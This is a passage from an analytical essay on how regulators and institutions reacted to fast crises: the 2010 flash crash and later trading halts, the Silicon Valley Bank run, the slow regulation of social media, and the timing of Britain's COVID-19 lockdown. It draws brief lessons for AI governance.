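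Regulators and exchanges had since made the circuit breakers harder to trigger. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) traces the change to 27 October 1997, the only day the breakers had operated. The Dow fell about 7% that day and the breakers closed the market half an hour early, which almost everyone involved considered an overreaction. In April 1998 the agencies approved new thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. They also let trading continue after a 10% fall at or after 2:30 p.m., so that the market could close normally.

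On 6 May 2010 the Dow reached its low shortly after 2:45 p.m., down about 9%. That was slightly too small a fall for the first threshold, and by that time of day only a 20% fall would have halted trading. The circuit breakers also measured the fall from the previous day's close, so a collapse within minutes counted the same as a slow decline of the same size.

Stop Logic reacted to the orders waiting in one market at that moment. The exchange had built it for quiet night-time trading in contracts with few buyers, and it had triggered several times during the crisis of autumn 2008. It worked in 2010 because orders in the E-Mini had briefly become as scarce as in those night-time markets.

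### From quick pauses to a record that took 14 years

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a stopgap, a trial of trading pauses for individual stocks. If an S&P 500 stock moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped across the United States for five minutes. In September, the SEC extended the trial to about 1,000 large companies and some funds. The pauses began only after a bad trade had occurred, and a joint advisory committee proposed keeping them but changing how they worked, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

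Their replacement, called limit up-limit down, is designed to prevent bad trades. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies, and exchanges reject trades outside it. If the share stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses. The SEC approved the bands in 2012, and exchanges began to use them in April 2013, 35 months after the crash. New market-wide thresholds took effect at the same time. All trading now halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, halts again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The S&P 500 had fallen more than 8% at its lowest on 6 May 2010, so the new rule would have paused trading that day.

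The slowest reform was to regulators' trading data. In 2010 regulators had no single record of who had placed which orders on which exchange. The agencies' staff called reconstructing even a few hours of trading an enormous undertaking, because traders worked in microseconds while data collection was neither standardised nor fully automated. Less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail that would follow every order across all markets. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported the system fully working on 15 July 2024, just over 14 years after the crash.

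By then the audit trail had also become very expensive. The SEC's 2016 estimate was $55.8 million a year, and the initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million, according to the agency's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. A federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to scrap the 2012 rule, run the system itself and pay for it with public money (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). Brokers would still report substantially the same information.

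For those 14 years, regulators could see much less of the trading they were supposed to supervise, and that trading outgrew their plans for recording it. The delay did not leave the market unprotected, because the audit trail does not stop crashes.

### How the safeguards behaved afterwards

The price bands had a hard test on 24 August 2015, when alarm about China's economy sent American shares sharply lower at the opening. The bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Many of the funds were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With some shares paused and others late to open, dealers could not tell what the baskets were worth, and many stopped trading. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 briefly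 fell about 26% while the index was down about 5%. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

The market functioned better in March 2020 than it had in 2010. As COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and each time the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes. Trading then resumed in an orderly way, without the penny trades of 2010. The index still closed 12% lower on 16 March, and it kept falling until the 23rd, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy bonds without a fixed limit. The halts kept the market working, but they could not remove investors' reason for selling, which was a real pandemic.

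China's experience is the best evidence that a badly designed trading halt can do harm. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close that, when trading resumed after the first halt, investors had a reason to sell before the market closed. The market closed early on 4 January, the rule's first trading day, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading.

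### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its deposits roughly tripled from the end of 2019 to the end of 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to keep until they matured were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 that federal insurance covers for each customer.

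On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion on Thursday. They had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday, but California's regulator closed the bank that morning. In 2008 depositors withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days from Washington Mutual, a savings bank with a similar amount of deposits.

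Many people blamed phones and social media for the run. Phones probably shortened it, but a bank with so many large, uninsured and closely connected customers would have been fragile without them. Investors and founders passed warnings through Twitter and private message groups, and customers could move millions of dollars from an app. Cookson and other finance researchers found that banks whose shares Twitter users had discussed more beforehand lost more of their market value during the panic. But banks could already send money electronically in 1984, when Continental Illinois lost a large part of its funding within days. Silicon Valley Bank's ten largest deposit accounts together held $13.3 billion. Economists at the New York Fed traced payments during March 2023, identified 22 banks that had suffered runs, and found that large depositors had driven the outflows.

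Supervisors criticised the bank's cash management in November 2021, 16 months before the run. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had not done enough about those they did identify. They had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, to get the bank to fix some of its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

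The Fed's review also blamed looser rules, introduced for mid-sized banks in 2019, and a cultural shift towards less assertive supervision, KQED reported. *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), published by regreport.info, quotes the review as saying that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Michael Barr, who wrote the review, had been in charge of supervision since July 2022, so he was partly responsible for the last eight months of inaction.

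### A rescue in one weekend

On Sunday evening, 12 March, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that depositors would have all their money on Monday morning, including amounts above the insurance limit. They did the same for Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed that day. The Fed also offered banks loans of up to a year against government-backed bonds, valued at their face amount instead of their lower market price. Banks could therefore pay depositors without selling their bonds at a loss.

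None of this needed a new law. A 1991 statute lets the FDIC go beyond the insurance limit when a failure threatens the wider system, if its board, the Fed's board and the Treasury Secretary agree. The Fed lent under the emergency power it had used to rescue AIG. Dodd-Frank had since narrowed that power but not removed it. Officials only had to decide whether to use powers they already had.

The weekend also helped them. The main systems for large payments were closed from Friday evening, so for about two days the panic could spread but most of the money could not move. This acted as an unplanned circuit breaker, but weekends may give less protection in future because the Fed launched an instant payment service in July 2023 that runs 24 hours a day, every day.

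The Fed's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral, was another prepared defence that failed. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged little collateral there, had not tested its access in 2022, and could not move more securities over quickly enough on the Thursday. A standing facility is of little use in a one-day run if pledging collateral takes longer than a day.

The FDIC estimated that protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks cost $16.3 billion, which it recovered through a charge on other, mostly larger, banks. Critics objected that big depositors would now have less reason to care whether their bank was sound. The panic didn't end at once, and First Republic, another Californian bank, failed on 1 May. But the authorities contained the run before it became a general banking collapse.

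The structural fix has been much weaker. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* reported that the central bank had signalled an overhaul of the rules for medium-sized lenders, and Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) described changes that Barr wanted in regulation and supervision. In July 2023 regulators advised banks, but did not require them, to test their access to emergency loans. The main rule would have made banks with at least $100 billion of assets count unrealised losses on some of their bonds against their capital, but it was part of the Basel III plan that regulators withdrew in 2026 in favour of a new proposal. Congress left the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance unchanged through 2025. In October 2025 the Fed announced that it would cut its supervision staff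 by about 30% and focus examiners on material financial risks. That focus addresses one failing, since supervisors had issued dozens of findings while underrating the risk from interest rates. But with fewer examiners, the Fed may find it harder to act on the problems it identifies.

### What a stop depends on

A threshold set in advance removes most of the recognition and decision lags, as Friedman observed of automatic stabilisers such as unemployment payments. It also lets institutions act on weak evidence if a false alarm does little harm. An unnecessary five-second pause does almost none, so the exchange could use a sensitive trigger. Closing the whole stock market early is much more harmful, which is why regulators raised the thresholds for market-wide halts after 1997 and had no such halt available in 2010.

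A stop also works only if all the dangerous activity passes through one point. Every E-Mini trade went through one exchange's computers. Shares traded in many places, so a pause in one could send orders to the others. AI companies can halt systems they run themselves, but not copies that someone else has taken or downloaded. The stop also has to leave time for something useful to happen. In May 2010 the companies behind the shares were worth about as much after five seconds as before, so buyers had a reason to return. In March 2023 the Fed could create the dollars depositors wanted.

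Most of these defences came from earlier disasters. The market-wide circuit breakers followed the crash of 1987, and deposit insurance and the Fed's emergency lending date from the Depression. The two episodes therefore support the adaptation premise mainly for dangers that resemble ones institutions have already survived. Stop Logic is a partial exception, because the exchange built it for a minor everyday problem and it happened to work in a much larger one.

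## Social media: two decades from mass adoption to binding duties

Social media took about a decade to spread through the world's population, which gave legislatures and regulators far longer to react than the two days in which depositors brought down Silicon Valley Bank. In most countries, they still took longer to react than social media took to spread.

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and had about a million users by the end of that year. It had 12 million at the end of 2006, about 360 million at the end of 2009 and a billion in October 2012. Its user count had doubled ten times in under eight years, or about once every nine months. Growth then slowed as the company ran short of new people to reach, and the next two billion users took almost eleven years. Germany's law for large social networks, the first major one of its kind, took full effect in January 2018, when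 Facebook had more than 2.1 billion monthly users. The European Union's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, by which time Facebook had three billion.

### A law older than the technology

The United States, where most of these companies are based, already had a law that covered them, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards and so behaved like a publisher. Another court had cleared a rival that did not check what its users wrote, so online services had a legal reason to leave everything up. Congress removed that reason in February 1996 with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts and lets the service remove material in good faith without becoming liable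 for the rest. Exceptions include federal crimes and copyright. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the protection applied even after a victim had told the company about the post.

Congress had message boards in mind, but it worded the shield to cover any "interactive computer service", which included Facebook. Unlike Prodigy, Facebook chooses which posts each person sees, and it makes more money if people keep looking. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected such recommendations too. The Supreme Court took a case on the question, but its May 2023 decision left the question open.

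*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) uses "regulatory debt" for what builds up when governments handle new technologies with laws written for other purposes. Section 230 also lengthened the recognition lag, because judges dismissed many suits against platforms before the companies had to hand over internal documents. As a result, outsiders learned little about what the companies knew.

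### Myanmar

Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar is the best-documented case of a platform ignoring specific warnings. Mobile phones became affordable there only in 2014, and many people used the internet almost entirely through Facebook. A 2018 Reuters investigation reconstructed the warnings. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a documentary maker, told a Facebook vice-president about hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In May 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, compared Facebook's role to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide in a talk at the company's headquarters. Early that year only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could read Burmese.

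On 25 August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked police posts in Myanmar, and the army responded by burning villages and killing their inhabitants. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and United Nations investigators called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. Facebook removed the army chief's account a year later. In November 2018 the company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". By then it had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

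The recognition lag was five years, and the first 45 months of it came before the massacres. Facebook could easily have afforded to hire a hundred reviewers in 2014 to enforce its existing rules against hate speech, and it needed no new law to do so. It is hard to say how many lives this would have saved. The army had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, without social media, and the UN investigators called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence. For the adaptation premise, the warnings matter more than Facebook's exact share of the blame. The company had the information and the means to act but was slow, presumably in part because Myanmar brought in very little advertising revenue.

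### Does social media harm adolescents?

In April 2011, the American Academy of Pediatrics published an early warning to doctors about "Facebook depression" in teenagers. The evidence was thin then, but it looked stronger by 2017, when the psychologist Jean Twenge argued that smartphones and social media explained a sudden rise in depression among American teenagers after about 2012. Girls were worst affected. In the main federal survey of high-school students, the share of girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021.

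In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure came from girls who already had such issues, and that many teenagers in the same research said Instagram helped them. The reply was fair, and the research was weak evidence of cause because it relied on teenagers' own opinions of what had affected them. But the company had found the result worrying enough to present internally and had not told the public.

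Researchers still disagree about whether social media harms adolescents' well-being. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) examined three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. The result can depend on which questions researchers use to measure well-being and which other factors they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of defensible combinations of these choices. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, not much more than eating potatoes did. Twenge, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others replied that this average combined boys with girls and television with Instagram. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20.

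The two estimates are closer than they sound. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, and a correlation of 0.20 explains 4%. Suppose social media use and depression both follow a bell curve. If they were unrelated, 50 of every 100 girls in the heavier-using half would also be in the more depressed half. With a correlation of 0.06, the number would be 52, and with 0.20 it would be 56. If the relationship is causal, the higher correlation would mean a great many more unhappy girls, though social media would still be a minor influence on any one of them.

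Neither figure shows which way the cause runs, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. The best evidence comes from Facebook's early growth. Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared students' mental health before and after it arrived, using colleges still without it as the control group. An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect that other research finds for losing a job. Hunt Allcott and other economists paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and the participants' well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. But the psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that many of those experiments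 were so short that participants were still missing their phones when researchers assessed them.

The college study has one advantage over the experiments, because whole groups of friends joined Facebook together. An experiment that takes one teenager off Instagram leaves her friends on it, so she may feel left out. However, the college students were older than the teenagers people worry about today, and the Facebook of 2005 had no endless video feed.

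Official bodies also reached different conclusions. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. Seven months later a National Academies committee found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the population. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about whether safety has been shown and the second is about whether harm has. A legislator who requires proof of harm before regulating will wait much longer to act than one who requires proof of safety to refrain.

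The companies also controlled much of the evidence. Luca Belli, who helped found Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, recalls in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that platforms began to let outside researchers use their data around 2017, but only at the platforms' discretion. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Collingridge expected people to learn about a technology's effects as it spread, but researchers lost some of their means of studying social media after it was already widely used.

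If the sceptics are right, the long recognition lag partly reflected good judgement. But the question is still open fifteen years after the paediatricians' warning, and a response that had to wait for an answer would still not have begun.

### From a law to a fine

Governments acted before the scientists agreed, often because of other harms such as hate speech and fraud. The table gives dates for four laws, from the government's first formal step to the first penalty.

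| | First formal step | Law passed | Main duties apply | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Network Enforcement Act | September 2015 | June 2017 | January 2018 | July 2019 |
| EU, Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | August 2023, for the largest platforms | December 2025 |
| UK, Online Safety Act | October 2017 | October 2023 | March 2025 | October 2025 |
| Australia, minimum age of 16 | September 2024 | November 2024 | December 2025 | No court case by 20 October 2026 |

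Germany was quick because it tried a voluntary agreement first and measured the result. In December 2015, Facebook, Google and Twitter promised to remove most illegal hate speech within 24 hours of a complaint. When a government-funded monitoring group tested them in early 2017, Facebook removed 39% of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported and Twitter removed 1%. Within weeks, the justice minister published a bill that gave large networks 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts, with fines of up to €50 million. The first fine was €2 million, imposed on Facebook for under-reporting complaints.

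The British law took eight years to produce its first fine, which was £20,000 against the message board 4chan for not answering the regulator's requests for information.

The EU act allows much larger penalties, up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The first fine was €120 million, against X, formerly Twitter. Chan (2025), in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, reported that the fine followed a two-year investigation and concerned three breaches of transparency rules, including paid blue checkmarks that misled users about who was behind an account. The US Secretary of State called the fine an attack on the American people, so European regulators now have to weigh American retaliation when they enforce the act.

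The Commission has since focused more on how platforms are designed. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a €200 million fine on the shopping site Temu for a poor risk assessment, and preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. Preliminary findings are accusations that the companies may answer, and they are not binding. On 6 November 2026, the EU told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, 2026).

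Some companies change course once a fine is near. Meta avoided one in November 2026 by making illegal posts easier to report, which had taken users up to 20 clicks (CNA, *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*, 2026). Three days later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused the company over scam advertisements that had been seen billions of times. The Commission had opened those proceedings 31 months earlier, in April 2024. Meta had identified the risk in each of its first four annual assessments, as the law required, but the Commission noted that the risk stayed largely unchanged throughout.

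### Australia's minimum age

Australia moved fastest. Parliament passed its minimum-age law eight days after the government introduced it, and platforms had a year to prepare. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty.

The regulator counted about 4.7 million accounts removed, deactivated or restricted in the first months, according to Social Media Today, but many children still had one. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compared surveys from just before the law took effect with a follow-up of about 1,000 children and parents three months after. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Among those who kept one, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children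 reported little or no change in their well-being. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

A smaller study of 408 adolescents in the British Medical Journal found even less effect. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reported that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or those of friends and relatives. The two figures measure different things, since a child can watch YouTube without an account. Three months is too short to judge the effect on mental health. A law that removes one account in five may still weaken the pressure to join. In the regulator's survey, the share of children who said most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%.

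The government responded quickly to the weak results. In June 2026 it proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October the regulator was using new powers to prepare a case over five services but had not filed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). Meta wants age checks in the operating system or app store instead. This would suit Meta because Apple and Google would do the work, but it would also put the check at a point that most phones pass through, as every E-Mini trade passed through one exchange. In November the High Court heard two constitutional challenges to the law, one from the forum Reddit (ABC News, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

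### American juries

Congress has done much less. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025. A narrower law enacted in May 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in late November 2026, as Belli noted. From 2022 onwards, several states passed laws to protect children online, but industry groups persuaded federal judges to block some of them as violations of free speech.

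Trials put the first real pressure on social media companies. Lawyers got around Section 230 by suing over product design, such as infinite scroll, instead of what users had posted. A New Mexico jury found against Meta on 24 March 2026, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who used their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles award was $6 million, which Meta earns in about 20 minutes. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by 10 July Meta had appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Thousands of similar claims are pending, so whether the legal theory survives matters more than the size of the award. Families have begun to bring comparable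 suits over chatbots.

### Advertisers, users and investors

Advertisers could have forced change sooner, since they provide nearly all of these platforms' revenue. They did so once, in a limited way. In March 2017 large companies pulled their advertisements from YouTube after newspapers found them beside extremist videos. Within weeks YouTube had tightened its rules on which channels could carry advertising, though this protected the brands more than the viewers. In July 2020 more than a thousand companies stopped advertising on Facebook in protest at hate speech. Facebook's revenue for July to September was still 22% higher than a year earlier, because its millions of small advertisers could not afford to leave.

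Users had even less power, and an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and other economists suggests why. American students said they would need $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 on average for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave it. Many of them were using a product they wished did not exist, because being the only one to leave was worse than staying. A law that applies to everyone might fix this problem, which a competitor cannot easily do, and that is the best argument for Australia's approach.

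Investors discouraged spending on safety. In July 2018 Facebook forecast slower growth and higher costs, some of them for safety, and lost 19% of its market value in a day. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so shareholders who wanted more caution could not have imposed it.

### Whether the delay was worth it

Defenders of a slow response say that it prevented some bad laws, and they have good examples. The act that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to show "indecent" material to minors online, and the Supreme Court struck that part down in 1997. If Congress had regulated social networks in the same way, it might have done lasting damage to free expression. Germany's law worried human rights groups because it fined networks for leaving illegal posts up but not for removing lawful ones, so networks would remove too much. Governments including Russia's cited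 it when they wrote harsher laws of their own. Even Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), which opens by calling Meta a terrible company, warned against celebrating the verdicts. Defenders of Section 230 generally argue that infinite scroll harms nobody unless the posts are harmful, so lawsuits over design are really lawsuits over speech, and that small sites could not survive the cost of fighting them.

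This is a strong argument against early restrictions on speech, but a poor one against the cheapest remedies, which restricted nobody's speech: more reviewers who could read Burmese, private accounts by default for children, and data for independent researchers. Instagram did not make accounts private by default for all users under 16 until September 2024, almost 14 years after it launched.

The other defence is that the harm was recoverable. For society as a whole this looks right. Australia can improve its age checks, and the share of American girls reporting persistent sadness had already fallen to 53% by 2023. But the defence fails for the Rohingya, most of whom are still in the camps in Bangladesh. The long lag was bearable mainly because Facebook's rapid growth ended. After 2012 its audience no longer doubled every nine months, so each further year of delay added roughly another year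 of the same harm. In 2008, a year's delay would have more than doubled the harm.

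## Containing COVID-19: the cost of weeks when infections double in days

In mid-March 2020, COVID-19 infections were doubling every three to four days in England, so a week's delay let the epidemic grow by about the same factor as Facebook's early audience had in eighteen months. Governments had plenty of warning. A few acted on it in January, but most waited until their hospitals were filling up.

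### From Wuhan to the lockdowns

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, gives the fullest chronology. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had requested the panel's inquiry. In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan, China, admitted patients with a pneumonia that doctors could not explain. The city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices on 30 December, and a Chinese business publication reported one of the notices the next morning. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December by three separate routes, including an email from Taiwan's disease control agency. The WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

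The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but no sequence became public until 11 January. In the meantime, China's health ministry told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. Other countries needed the genome to design tests and begin work on vaccines. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people, and three days later the authorities locked down Wuhan.

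The WHO's highest level of alert at the time was a "public health emergency of international concern". Its advisory committee split on 22 and 23 January over whether to recommend declaring one. The director-general did so on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The committee thought countries could still stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The eight-day delay may have made little difference, because most governments did so little after the declaration. By 11 March, when the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, there were about 37,000 confirmed cases outside China. Cases there had doubled between eight and nine times in six weeks, or about once every five days, though some of the growth came from wider testing.

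The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Most governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and while they were unsure how serious it was, waiting seemed less harmful than acting. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, used the same phrase about Britain. It found that all four of the UK's governments knew that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. They relied partly on "misleading assurances" that the country was ready. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world.

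Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair the government's emergency committee on the virus until 2 March. Italy locked down nationally on 9 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that Britain had several times more cases than officials had estimated. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid social contact and asked whole households to stay at home if one member had symptoms. It ordered a lockdown on 23 March, four days after California issued the first statewide US stay-at-home order.

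Britain's recognition lag, counted from the WHO's declaration, was about six weeks, and its decision lag was ten days. People obeyed the lockdown almost at once, but many had already caught the virus and had yet to fall seriously ill. The mathematician Christina Pagel recalls in *We are learning the wrong lessons from lockdown* that daily hospital admissions in England passed 1,000 by 23 March and reached 3,000 at the beginning of April.

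### What one week cost in England

Hallett said that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure comes from a model by researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere, which Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) described in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. The model groups people by age and stage of infection (susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, and recovered or dead) and treats care homes and hospital patients separately. The researchers fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys in each of seven regions, letting the transmission rate change around the dates of major policies. They then moved those dates and reran the model to estimate how different timing would have changed the epidemic.

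If lockdown had started a week earlier, deaths would have fallen from 48,600 to 25,600. The 95% range for the lower figure is 15,900 to 38,400, so the reduction could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds. If lockdown had started a week later, deaths would have risen to 132,800. On these estimates, the government's delay caused 23,000 deaths, and another week would have caused 84,000 more.

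Simple exponential growth would suggest a larger benefit from acting earlier. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in a week, so acting a week earlier should prevent about 80% of deaths. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, came close to this with a much simpler model. They found that confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day once the advice of 16 March had taken effect, then shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown. Bringing both the advice and the lockdown forward a week removes seven days of growth at 21%. Since 1.21⁷ is about 3.8, this cuts cases by 74%. They estimated that there would have been 34,000 fewer deaths and that the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

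One reason for a lower figure is that people had begun to change their behaviour before 23 March, but this can't fully explain the 48%. Moving only the lockdown earlier would have replaced a week of growth at 6% a day, which multiplies cases by just 1.5. But the modellers' scenario moved the advice earlier too, as one of them, Neil Ferguson, confirmed when the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026) examined the figure. Some of the remaining gap may reflect caution before 16 March, since on 12 March the government had already told people with symptoms to isolate. Care homes may account for more of it. They had an estimated 28% of the deaths, and in the model the virus kept spreading inside them after the lockdown began.

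The government's scientific advisers had also misjudged the doubling time. Their committee, SAGE, put it at five to six days in its minutes of 16 March. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies infections by only about 2.4. Ministers who accepted the estimate would have thought waiting about half as harmful as it was.

The regulator objected mainly to the wording of the inquiry's summary, which said that modelling "has established" the reduction. No model can do that. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the inquiry that the word was too definitive, but he stood by the finding that lockdown came a week too late. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reported further objections from the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They were right that the model does not separate the effect of the law from that of voluntary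 caution, but wrong that no scientific journal had published it.

In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) make the more serious criticism that infections in England were already falling before lockdown. They worked backwards from daily deaths, using the time from infection to death, which has a median of about 23 days. A large antibody survey that asked people when their symptoms had started gave a similar curve with a slightly earlier peak. They also point out that governments impose lockdowns last, while cases are still rising, so a lockdown will always seem to have caused the fall in cases, even if an earlier measure had already worked. They fault the models for largely ignoring differences between people. The most sociable people tend to catch a virus first, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly.

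It is hard to tell whether infections peaked before or after the lockdown of 23 March. In the data used by Arnold and colleagues, confirmed cases began to fall between 3 and 7 April. If people took about ten days to fall ill and get tested in hospital, infections peaked very close to the lockdown. But even if Wood and colleagues are right that the peak came before it, speed still mattered, because milder measures would have been enough to turn the epidemic and could have done so sooner. Hallett similarly thought that if the restrictions of 16 March had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary.

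Wood and colleagues also question whether the restrictions were worth the cost. They put the benefit at no more than 3 million years of life and the cost at £1 trillion or more, which is over £300,000 per year of life and more than ten times what the health service normally pays. They accept that some of that cost would have arisen anyway, because frightened people stay at home without being told to. Their argument is a good reason to avoid long lockdowns, and the surest way to avoid one was to act while cases were few.

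It is less certain whether an earlier lockdown would have saved lives over the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues warned that locking down earlier could have caused a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come earlier. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* noted that the inquiry did not claim the final British toll of 227,000 would have been lower. But vaccines arrived in December 2020, so anyone who avoided infection until then had a much better chance of surviving it.

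### The American test

Britain tested too few people to see how far the virus had spread. The United States had a worse problem, because its official test did not work for most of February. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had designed its own test instead of adopting a German one that the WHO had published in January. It began sending kits to state laboratories in the first week of February, and within days many laboratories found that the kits reacted even to samples containing no virus. In December 2021 CDC scientists reported that one of the test's three components was contaminated and another was badly designed.

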